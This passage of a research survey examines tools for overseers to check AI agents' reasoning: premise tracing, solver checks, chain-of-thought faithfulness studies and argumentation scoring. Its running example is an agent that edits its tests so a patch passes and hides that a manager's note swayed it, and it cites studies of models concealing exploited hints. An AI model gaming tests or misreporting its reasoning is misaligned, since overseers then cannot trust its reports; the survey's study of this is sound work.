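They also tried asking about each pair of steps separately. This took many more queries and tended to add indirect premises, such as s₁ for s₄.

In ASPIC+ terms, the third check tests whether a step should be labelled "strict". An accumulation error is a later step that is valid but has lost its support because an attack on an earlier conclusion succeeded.

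The minimality condition works less well outside mathematics, where several independent reasons often support the same claim. If passing tests and an engineer's review would each be enough to support the patch, no minimal set contains both. The record should then list two arguments for the claim, so that an overseer who defeats one can see that the other still supports it.

#### The PERL experiments

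To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from four collections of mathematical problems, including GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions. PERL contains correct solutions, incorrect ones, and correct ones that GPT-4o altered to add errors. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of o1-preview's premise labels and 5 of its error labels.

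The better models found about 90% or more of the labelled premises, a measure called recall. Llama 3.1 70B reached 96–98% on all four collections. Precision was lower. It was about 70% on MATH for both Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, so roughly three in ten of the premises they listed were unnecessary. Mukherjee and colleagues care mainly about recall, because a missing premise can make a sound step impossible to verify. Extra premises would matter more to a human overseer, who has to read each one.

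Overall, they report that checking each step against its premises, instead of the whole solution so far, improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. Individual results varied more than that. Qwen 2.5 72B gained 17 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 on MATH. For the incorrect GSM8K solutions, the accuracy on each kind of step was:

| Model and what it saw | Correct steps | Native errors | Accumulation errors |
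|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole solution | 97% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89% | 75% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, whole solution | 96% | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94% | 55% | 45% |

PARC's largest gains are for accumulation errors, which it finds by following links after it has identified the native errors. An overseer mostly needs to find the native errors, because correcting one may repair everything that depends on it. The gains for native errors were smaller but still useful, at 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 7 for GPT-4o.

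False alarms also increased. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on correct solutions to MATH problems fell from 96% to 78%. The models tested (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o) date from 2024. Current models make fewer mistakes on such problems and may need less help finding them, so the size of the gain probably doesn't carry over to them.

### Where an error shows and where it began

A mistake can look reasonable when it first appears. Suppose a coding agent assumes early on that a table has one row per customer, and nothing before that step contradicts the assumption. An overseer notices a problem only several steps later, when the agent deletes what look like duplicate rows. The overseer would be right to object to the deletion, but other steps may rely on the same assumption.

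*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method that tries to find the first wrong step in such cases. PRO divides the reasoning into blocks and has a language model check whether each block follows from what came before and whether it provides a valid basis for the next block. If a block passes the first check but fails the second, PRO breaks the two blocks into smaller steps and checks again. The model then proposes up to five places where the error might have started. PRO rewrites each candidate to see whether the inconsistency goes away, and the model uses the results to choose between them.

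On 400 GSM8K solutions in which people had marked the first error, PRO located it in 68–81% of the faulty solutions, depending on the model, compared with 58–78% for PARC. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the four models, PRO mostly prevented false alarms. The model also reached 81% when it read the whole solution without PRO, but it wrongly faulted about a fifth of the correct solutions, compared with 5% when it used PRO.

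Medical reasoning was much harder. PRO found 27–42% of the first errors there, compared with 18–36% for PARC, but with every model it also flagged more correct reasoning as wrong than PARC did. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it rejected about half of the correct cases. An overseer who acted on every error PRO reported would waste a lot of time.

Wang and colleagues tested PRO on an arithmetic task of varying depth, and its advantage grew with longer chains. At depth 2, PRO and a method that checks each block only against earlier ones both scored about 99%. At depth 8, PRO scored 57% and the other method 47%. This suggests that premise links matter most in long answers, where an overseer can follow them back from the step that failed.

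### Checking steps with a solver

PARC and PRO rely on language models to judge whether a step follows. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Z3, a conventional program that tests whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The reasoning model writes each step in three parts: the premises, an explanation containing unstated background (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts into formulas. Z3 then tests whether the premises, the explanation and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they cannot, the conclusion follows.

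In LogicTrack, GPT-4o-mini separately judges whether a step's premises come from the problem and whether the added background is acceptable. When a step scores badly, the reasoning model gets feedback and tries again. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the best version and moves on.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. The average share of unverified steps fell for every model, from 42% to 19% for Llama 3.1 8B but only from 63% to 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. LogicTrack selects steps using the same check that produces these figures, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Final-answer accuracy is a better test, and it rose by 0.2 to 7.8 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini gained the most, going from 71% to 78%, but only 47% of its answers were both correct and verified at every step.

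They also compared checking premises with checking inference steps, running each check separately on a set of tax-law problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the premise check raised accuracy by 10.7 points and the inference check by 12.9. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 11.0 and 9.6 points. Both checks clearly helped, but two small models and one set of problems are too little evidence to show whether attacking premises or inferences matters more in general.

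The Z3 solver suits strict steps. It would accept the step from "this patch passes its tests" to "this patch is safe" only if the explanation stated that every patch that passes its tests is safe, which is false. LogicTrack instructs the model not to fill logical gaps this way, so the step should fail. But passing tests is still a good reason to think that a patch is safe, so a record has to keep such steps while leaving them open to undercutting.

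### GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) leaves this kind of judgment to people. Its system helps a person reason through a collection of documents with a language model. It extracts the parts of Toulmin's model from the documents, including qualifiers, which limit the strength or scope of a claim. These parts become nodes in a graph, and fixed rules specify which types can be linked. A rebuttal can target a claim, its grounds or its warrant, which is broader than Toulmin's use of the word. These three kinds of rebuttal correspond closely to rebutting, undermining and undercutting.

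GroundWork keeps the extracted graph separate from a second graph in which the person builds an argument. The person can edit the second graph directly, but the language model can only propose changes, which take effect when the person accepts them through an operation called PROMOTE. A similar rule for the patch would prevent an agent from deleting an inconvenient exception without the overseer's approval.

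In one worked example, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. GroundWork finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour, twelve of them from studies in mice, and four against. In a clinical trial, the response rate was lower with the drug (27.7%) than without it (36.0%). The favourable argument needs a warrant that results in mice carry over to patients. None of the six papers states this, so GroundWork supplies it and marks it as inferred. The researcher then narrows the claim to mice.

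She also accepts a rebuttal that the results may not transfer between species, and places it against the claim. In ASPIC+ terms, this rebuttal is an undercut and belongs with the warrant. People can choose the wrong kind of link even when the right one is available.

Vink and colleagues showed the system to four professionals (a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist) in guided sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, though the executive described warrants as inferences from prior knowledge. They also wanted information that the graph's structure didn't capture. The attorney gives more weight to recent cases and higher courts, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not been peer reviewed. The source field in a record should therefore include the date and type of each source. In these sessions, the researchers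 did not compare the system with another tool or measure how many errors people caught.

### Premises that nobody wrote down

The warrant about mice was the weakest part of the argument for the drug, and a reader could easily have missed it because it appeared in none of the six papers. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, tested whether a language model can help recover unstated premises. They took 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts. In a third of the pairs the first statement supported the second, in a third it attacked the second, and in the rest the two were unrelated. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the missing premises, other programs translated the statements and premises into logic, and a solver worked out the relation between the statements.

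Without added premises, the system classified 43% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding one premise raised accuracy to 51%, and adding a chain of four raised it to 55.5%. A fifth premise lowered accuracy slightly.

These gains are hard to interpret, because Feng and Hunter told DeepSeek the correct relation before it wrote the premises, and added no premises for unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can connect two statements when it has been told they are connected. An overseer usually doesn't know whether they are, and a model that can write a plausible link on request may also write one for a bad argument. Feng and Hunter also counted undercuts as contradictions, although an undercut doesn't imply that the claim is false.

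One of their examples, which argues that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell, shows a further problem. Asked for a single missing premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. Asked for a chain, it wrote that the smell indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, and so on through air pollution and human health. A critic could refute the step about gases without refuting the original argument, whose author may just have disliked the smell.

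As Hitchcock argued about warrants, many different rules can license the same step, so it is better for the agent to state its rule when it answers than for someone to reconstruct it later. If an overseer has to fill a gap, the record should mark the addition as inferred, as GroundWork does, and the agent should be able to accept it or offer another rule before the dispute continues.

### When a program checks the proof

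A formal proof has no such gaps. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a program called the kernel checks that every step follows. Every step of an accepted proof is therefore strict, so overseers can attack only its axioms and assumptions.

Simpler notations can offer some of the same benefits. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 language models work with proofs, mostly in a logical language small enough to explain in a short prompt. Their checker ignores minor slips in notation and reports the first substantive error. The models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown the same inference in isolation. This supports giving each step its own entry, because an overseer could then send steps back one at a time, even to the model that wrote them. But the problems were abstract,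 so the models had no sources to check and no exceptions to consider.

A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, points out that when a language model writes both the theorem and the proof, the kernel checks the proof but not whether the theorem expresses what the overseer wanted to know or covers all the relevant cases. Yin describes a similar failure in a checker that had passed all 42 of its own test cases. The language model under review gave the checker the wrong subproblems, so the checker's correct answers were of little use.

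Suppose the agent proves that the patched program never deletes an active customer's entry. The proof may be valid and the patch still dangerous if the formal definition of "active" leaves out customers whose accounts are on hold. The record should therefore list the theorem and "the patch is safe" as separate claims, with a defeasible step between them. The kernel can check the proof while the overseer reads the definitions and looks for customers they omit.

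## Whether the stated argument produced the answer

A record can have true premises and valid steps and still not describe how the agent reached its answer. Suppose a manager's note in the task says that the release has to go out today, and this note leads the agent to call the patch safe. The agent's record cites only the passing tests. When the overseer shows that the agent edited the tests, the agent drops that argument and cites an old code review instead. The overseer has corrected the record, but the note still affects the agent's answer, and a similar note may affect its answer about the next patch.

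Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test for it in three main ways. They can plant a cue that sways the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They can remove or alter a stated premise and see whether the answer changes. They can also attack the argument, which should change the answer if the attack is sound but not otherwise.

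### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often followed a planted suggestion without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known later version in 2025 on two reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. It also reports that when training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The last result is the most worrying for the patch, since an agent that edits its tests is also exploiting a flaw in how people grade it.

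Young then tried similar hints on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those about their own earlier answer. Model size made little difference to the rate.

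These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, and Young found 75%. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the model may have changed between studies. A second way of scoring Young's data gave 95%. So none of these figures measures how often a model will leave out a real influence on its work. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. For example, Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

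Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short explanation omits some of what influenced the answer. They tested three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. When they sampled many responses to the same question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples hardly raised this chance for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

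There is a good case that leaving a hint out of the stated reasoning doesn't make the rest of that reasoning false. But an overseer usually gets one response, and can't undermine a premise that the response omits, whatever the reason.

### Changing a premise

The second kind of test also goes back to 2023, when Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied by task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, explain some of that variation. They took problems that a model had solved correctly and corrupted one step of the reasoning by changing a number, negating a factual premise or ruling out the correct option. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model could follow the bad step to a wrong answer, correct it, or carry on as if it weren't there.

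Gemma 2 9B followed the bad step in 4% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The low rate on grade-school problems suggests that the model could get the answer without the written step. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of corruption. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate was about 16 times higher on hard arithmetic than on the easy problems. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. A small model with reasoning training followed bad steps less often in general.

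An objection to a premise is therefore most likely to change the answer when the problem is hard for the model. This helps overseers, who need the most help with hard problems, but a bad premise also does more damage on those problems. However, all three models were small, and Jia and Mu put false steps into correct reasoning. An overseer tries to correct a false step, and a model may respond differently to that.

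An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes some null results to redundancy, because a model that loses an important step can often recover the answer from the others. If passing tests and a code review each support the patch, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the agent relied on both. A conclusion left in the reasoning can also confound the test. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of thought mostly follows the answer stated in it. If an experimenter alters a premise but leaves "so the patch is safe" at the end, the test may only measure the effect of that sentence. Jia and Mu avoided this by deleting everything after the altered step.

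Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without altering any of them. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches its original answer if it continues from the reasoning so far, s, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability once step a has been added. The importance of the step, which they call its advantage, is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

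They estimated both probabilities by letting the model finish 50 times from each point, and they counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but that statement had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

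Du and colleagues also combined this measure with a planted cue, using the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential step. With it, 15% did, and the model's answer matched the cue 95% of the time. In most of these responses, the cue had determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned the cue had no effect on it. This closely resembles the case of the manager's note.

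It would help if overseers could tell from the text which steps mattered, but Du and colleagues found that language models mostly can't. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of what the noise in the estimates would allow. Training helped with responses that ended in a wrong answer, where the top 0.5% of the steps it picked were consequential more than half the time. It helped much less with correct ones. (A step with no advantage can still be logically necessary. A model that evaluates a logical formula correctly from any starting point gains nothing from writing out one part of it, although the answer depends on that part.)

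### Arguing against a correct answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to unsound attacks, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They first instructed each model to write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for each wrong option, and left out the cases where it refused. They then asked the model the question in a new session. If it answered correctly, they told it that some reasoning supported another choice, showed it the argument and asked again.

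These arguments are rebuttals. Nikeghbal and colleagues either left them unattributed or told the model that it had written them in an earlier session. They also showed each model anonymous ten-sentence arguments written by the other models. The table gives the share of correct answers that each model abandoned.

| Model | Own argument, anonymous | Own argument, labelled as its own | Own argument, anonymous, ten sentences | Other models' arguments, ten sentences |
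|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 13.6% |
| Mean | 48.7% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 48.6% |

Even the model that switched least gave up more than one in six of its correct answers. Every model was more likely to switch when told that the same argument was its own, by 7 points on average. Other models' arguments caused no more switching on average than a model's own, though they caused more in three of the models and less in the rest. Which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in these comparisons, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%.

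The steadiest models also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues picked the argument that had swayed the most models, and GPT-5.1 wrote about a quarter of these. This collection, called MAXFLIP, raised the average to 61.5%. Some increase was guaranteed because they chose the arguments by their effect on the same seven models, but a critic who can try many arguments before choosing one has the same advantage.

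The subject also mattered, with models abandoning 21% of correct answers in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes, where it is easier to make a plausible case for another option. An agent that can recheck its work probably keeps more correct answers than one that has to weigh two plausible paragraphs. Nikeghbal and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may be lower for an agent that thinks before it replies.

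*Who Flips?* doesn't test sound attacks, so a model that ignored every attack would get a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) addresses this by separately measuring how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back without new information and how often it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. An overseer wants the first rate to be low and the second high, but training a model to resist pressure can reduce both.

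*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single rate. Using about 760,000 short exchanges, Huang and Zhang ranked eleven frontier models by how often they switched when a user asserted the opposite answer, and again by how often they switched when a user challenged the answer without proposing another. The two rankings were almost unrelated. The reasoning shown also varied, as one model reworked the problem and corrected itself while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

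The kind of objection seems to matter too. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon correct answers 20% of the time. Criticizing the structure of its reasoning never did, as long as the critic didn't also say that its earlier answer was wrong. Such criticism also corrected wrong answers in models that the question alone didn't sway. This is some evidence for attacking a particular premise or inference instead of just disputing the conclusion.

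But a model that responds well to both sound and unsound attacks could still have reached its first answer without using the argument it stated. The agent might withdraw its claim about the patch when it learns that the tests were edited, only because it can no longer defend the claim. That would show that the objection worked this time, but not whether the manager's note led to the original answer.

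### When outsiders can't see the reasoning

Many overseers can't run all these tests because model providers hide the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but newer models return no reasoning text by default. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, for developers to send back with the next message. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a similar arrangement for o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic says it hides the reasoning to prevent misuse, and OpenAI cites safety.

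An outsider can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes, but can look for an acknowledgment of the hint only in the published text. Young's results suggest that this text would omit many acknowledgments that appear in the reasoning. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

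A summary of a model's reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop hedges and changes of direction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they did not test this. If they are right, an overseer could refute a step that the summarizer added, or miss a doubt about a premise that the summary left out.

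Outsiders also can't alter a step in encrypted reasoning. They can attack only the published justification, which includes any record the agent writes on request. The provider can read the original reasoning, so its staff could compare the two and report whether the justification omits an influence, but outsiders would have to trust that report.

### Judging the argument on its own merits

An overseer who wants to know whether a patch deletes records can examine the agent's argument without asking whether it produced the answer. Similarly, a proof is just as good if its author guessed the theorem first. The argument fails if a premise is false, even one the agent sincerely relied on, but an argument that survives every attack is a reason to accept the claim even if the agent made it up after reaching its answer.

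Overseers would still need this check even if the model's reasoning were faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A model's written reasoning can be wrong even when the model needed it to get the answer.

Checking the argument can be difficult, though. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade security analyses of computer code. The graders saw the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, so they could judge each analysis without knowing whether the reasoning was faithful. Of 34 analyses that people had marked incorrect, the graders marked only 4 as incorrect. All three graders accepted an incorrect argument that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program underestimate the memory it needed. This could not happen, because the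 measuring and copying functions all stop at the same null character.

Knowing the right answer may not help much with finding a bad step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a trusted reference answer while they checked reasoning for errors. The share of faulty reasoning the models caught rose by 30 percentage points when the conclusion was wrong, but there was no evidence of improvement when the conclusion was right. When the reference answer was false, the models flagged far more sound reasoning as faulty, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the error at a step in the middle. Someone convinced that the patch is dangerous may likewise find fault with a good premise.

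A defeasible argument, unlike a proof, can fail because of one omitted exception. An agent that chose its answer first and then looked for reasons is more likely to have left such an exception out. The overseer can still assess the argument on its merits, but should search harder for missing evidence if the agent had another motive for its answer.

Whether the stated argument produced the answer matters most when the overseer wants to predict what the agent will do next. If the manager's note produced the verdict, the agent may approve the next patch even if its tests fail, and the overseer couldn't tell this from even a flawless argument about the current patch. There is also evidence that models use different patterns of argument to reach a verdict and to defend it, so the defence may be a poor guide to later decisions.

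An overseer can test whether the stated argument produced the answer by using it to predict how the agent will behave when the inputs change. *Position* (2026), which proposes training language models for self-consistency, counts reasoning as faithful if the model's behaviour on altered inputs matches what the reasoning implies. The overseer could give the agent the same patch with failing tests and keep the manager's note, then restore the tests and remove the note. If the verdict changes with the tests but not with the note, both predictions from the agent's explanation were correct. Outsiders can do this without seeing any hidden reasoning, but they must first think of the note as a possible influence. Alternatively, a program can calculate the answer from the argument graph, so that the stated argument produces the answer by design.

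## Computing the answer from the arguments

When a language model writes both an answer and an argument for it, the overseer can't be sure that the answer depends on the argument. A system can guarantee that it does by having the model write only the arguments and using a fixed procedure to calculate the answer from them. ABDA-NL works roughly like this, since a conventional program determines which arguments win. Other systems use numbers instead of its labels, so an objection can weaken an argument without removing it.

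### Argumentative LLMs

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use this approach to judge whether a claim is true. Their system, which they call an argumentative LLM (for "large language model"), has three steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two.
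2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The claim itself either gets a score from the model or starts at a neutral 0.5.
3. A fixed formula combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. If the result is above 0.5, the system answers "true", and otherwise "false".

The first two steps produce a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, R⁻ contains the attacks, R⁺ contains the supports, and τ gives each argument its base score. "Bipolar" means that arguments can support as well as attack each other, whereas Dung's graphs contain only attacks. Freedman and colleagues require the graph to be a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim.

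The formula, DF-QuAD, starts at the ends of the tree, where an argument's strength is just its base score, and works towards the claim. Take an argument with base score v₀ and attackers of strength v₁, …, vₙ. The combined strength of the attackers is

vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The combined strength of the supporters, vₛ, comes from the same calculation. The argument's own strength is then

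- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers are at least as strong as the supporters,
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters are stronger.

### The patch in numbers

Suppose the claim that the patch is safe starts with strength 0.5. The argument that all the tests pass supports it with strength 0.8, and the argument that a trial run deleted records attacks it with strength 0.6. The support is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the system answers that the patch is safe.

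The overseer now objects that the agent edited the tests, and gives this objection a strength of 0.5. If the overseer aims it at the argument about the tests, that argument's strength falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attack from the trial run is then 0.2 stronger than the support from the tests, and the claim's strength falls to 0.4. If the overseer aims the objection at the claim instead, it combines with the attack from the trial run for a total attack strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This equals the support, so the claim's strength is 0.5.

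It would be wrong to conclude that objections generally do more damage when they target a supporter. Freedman and colleagues also tried a formula called the quadratic energy model. It subtracts the total strength of the attackers from the total strength of the supporters to get E, and then moves the argument a fraction E²/(1 + E²) of the way towards 1 or 0. Applied to the patch, the two formulas give:

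| Objection of strength 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Aimed at the argument about the tests | 0.40 | 0.501 |
| Aimed at the claim | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With the quadratic formula, the verdict stays "safe" when the objection targets the tests, and the objection weakens the claim more when it targets the claim directly. The two formulas had similar accuracy in Freedman and colleagues' experiments, so the choice between them may matter little on average. But it can change the verdict in a close case, and the overseer can't tell from the patch which formula is right.

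Numerical strengths help with a problem in ASPIC+, where an undercut always succeeds, however weak it is. Under DF-QuAD, a doubtful report that the tests were edited, with a strength of 0.1, lowers the claim's strength only from 0.60 to 0.56. However, 20 such reports would lower it to about 0.25, because the formula treats each one as separate evidence. A rival AI system could therefore still win by repeating one rumour in 20 forms, unless somebody merges the duplicates.

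### What the contestability proofs guarantee

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD responds to corrections in the right direction. They call an argument "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The objection about edited tests is con, and a reply that attacks this objection would be pro. The two properties are:

- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
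- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

Ordinary prompting doesn't guarantee this, since a model that reads an objection may ignore it or abandon a correct answer. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. Lowering the score to 0.5 corrected the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that displays the graph and lets people make such changes.

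The properties don't guarantee that a correction has any effect, though. If one supporter has strength 1, the combined support is 1 whatever the other supporters' scores are, and refuting all the others changes nothing. (The quadratic energy model satisfies stricter versions of both properties.)

An overseer needs the verdict to change when an objection is justified, but the formula cannot check this and treats bad objections the same as good ones. The result therefore depends heavily on who sets an objection's score. If the agent can score the overseer's objection at 0.05, the claim stays well above 0.5. If the overseer sets the scores, one mistaken objection scored at 1 can remove a sound argument completely.

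### How accurate the verdicts are

To test argumentative LLMs, Freedman and colleagues turned three existing question sets into true-or-false claims. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires reasoning through unstated steps, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. Each set had 500 claims, half of them true. They compared the system with asking a model directly, asking it to write a chain of thought first, and asking only for its confidence in the claim. The table gives some results for the version with one argument on each side.

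| Model and claims | Asked directly | Chain of thought | Confidence only | Arguments, model scores the claim | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 77% | 76% | 77% | 81% | 72% |
| Mixtral, StrategyClaim | 68% | 64% | 67% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 78% | 79% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 75% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
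| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 74% | 72% | 71% | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 85% | 82% | 83% | 74% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought, which is fair for the version in which the model scores the claim. But the model produces that score in the same way in the "confidence only" condition, so the difference in accuracy between the two is what the arguments add. That difference averages 0.3 percentage points over all 22 combinations of model and dataset. When the claim started with a score of 0.5, so that only the arguments could affect the verdict, accuracy was nearly 6 points lower than when the model scored the claim.

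This is a serious problem for oversight because the claim's base score is the only number in the graph with no argument attached. One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scored 0.85, the attacking argument scored 0.70, and the claim ended at 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, these scores imply a base score of about 0.71, so the two arguments moved the claim's score by only 0.04.

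A high base score can also protect a claim from a good objection. In the patch example, the claim started at 0.5 and the objection to the tests lowered it to 0.4. If the agent had started the claim at 0.9, the same objection would have lowered it only to 0.72, and the system would still label the patch safe. An overseer who wants the verdict to depend on the arguments should start the claim at 0.5 and accept some loss of accuracy. That loss may be smaller with current models, which are much stronger than those tested, but it was still 9 points for GPT-4o, the largest of them.

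### One arrow for two objections

The agent's argument about the tests can fail because the tests never ran (undermining) or because the agent edited them (undercutting). A quantitative bipolar framework represents each objection as an attack on the same supporting argument. If each has strength 0.5, either one lowers the supporting argument's strength from 0.8 to 0.4 and the claim's from 0.6 to 0.4.

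To get base scores, Freedman and colleagues prompt the model to consider both how well an argument supports the statement and whether the argument is true, and to answer with one percentage. A low score could therefore mean that the premise is doubtful, irrelevant, or a bit of both.

A person can still read the text of each objection and see what it is about, but the program can't use that information. Suppose the agent is accused of editing the tests and replies with proof that the tests ran. The reply doesn't address the accusation, but if the model records it as an attack on the objection, the formula will weaken the objection. The reply wouldn't count as an attack in ASPIC+, where an attack has to contradict a particular premise, conclusion or rule.

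The tree structure also requires a separate branch for each argument, even when two arguments for the patch rely on the same test run. The formula counts them as separate support, so two arguments of strength 0.6 combine to 0.84. An overseer who shows that the tests never ran has to enter the objection on both branches.

Numerical systems could separate an argument's truth from its relevance by giving each attack or support arrow a weight, in addition to the arguments' base scores. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies frameworks of this kind. With separate weights, an overseer could lower the base score of "all the tests pass" if the tests may not have run, or lower the weight of its arrow if the agent edited the tests. The claim it supports might end up with the same strength either way, but the graph would show which part the overseer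 doubted.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues instead ask which changes to the weights would give the claim a desired strength. This helps a user whose preferences differ from the system's. But an overseer who starts from a desired verdict and looks for weights that produce it has not found anything wrong with the argument.

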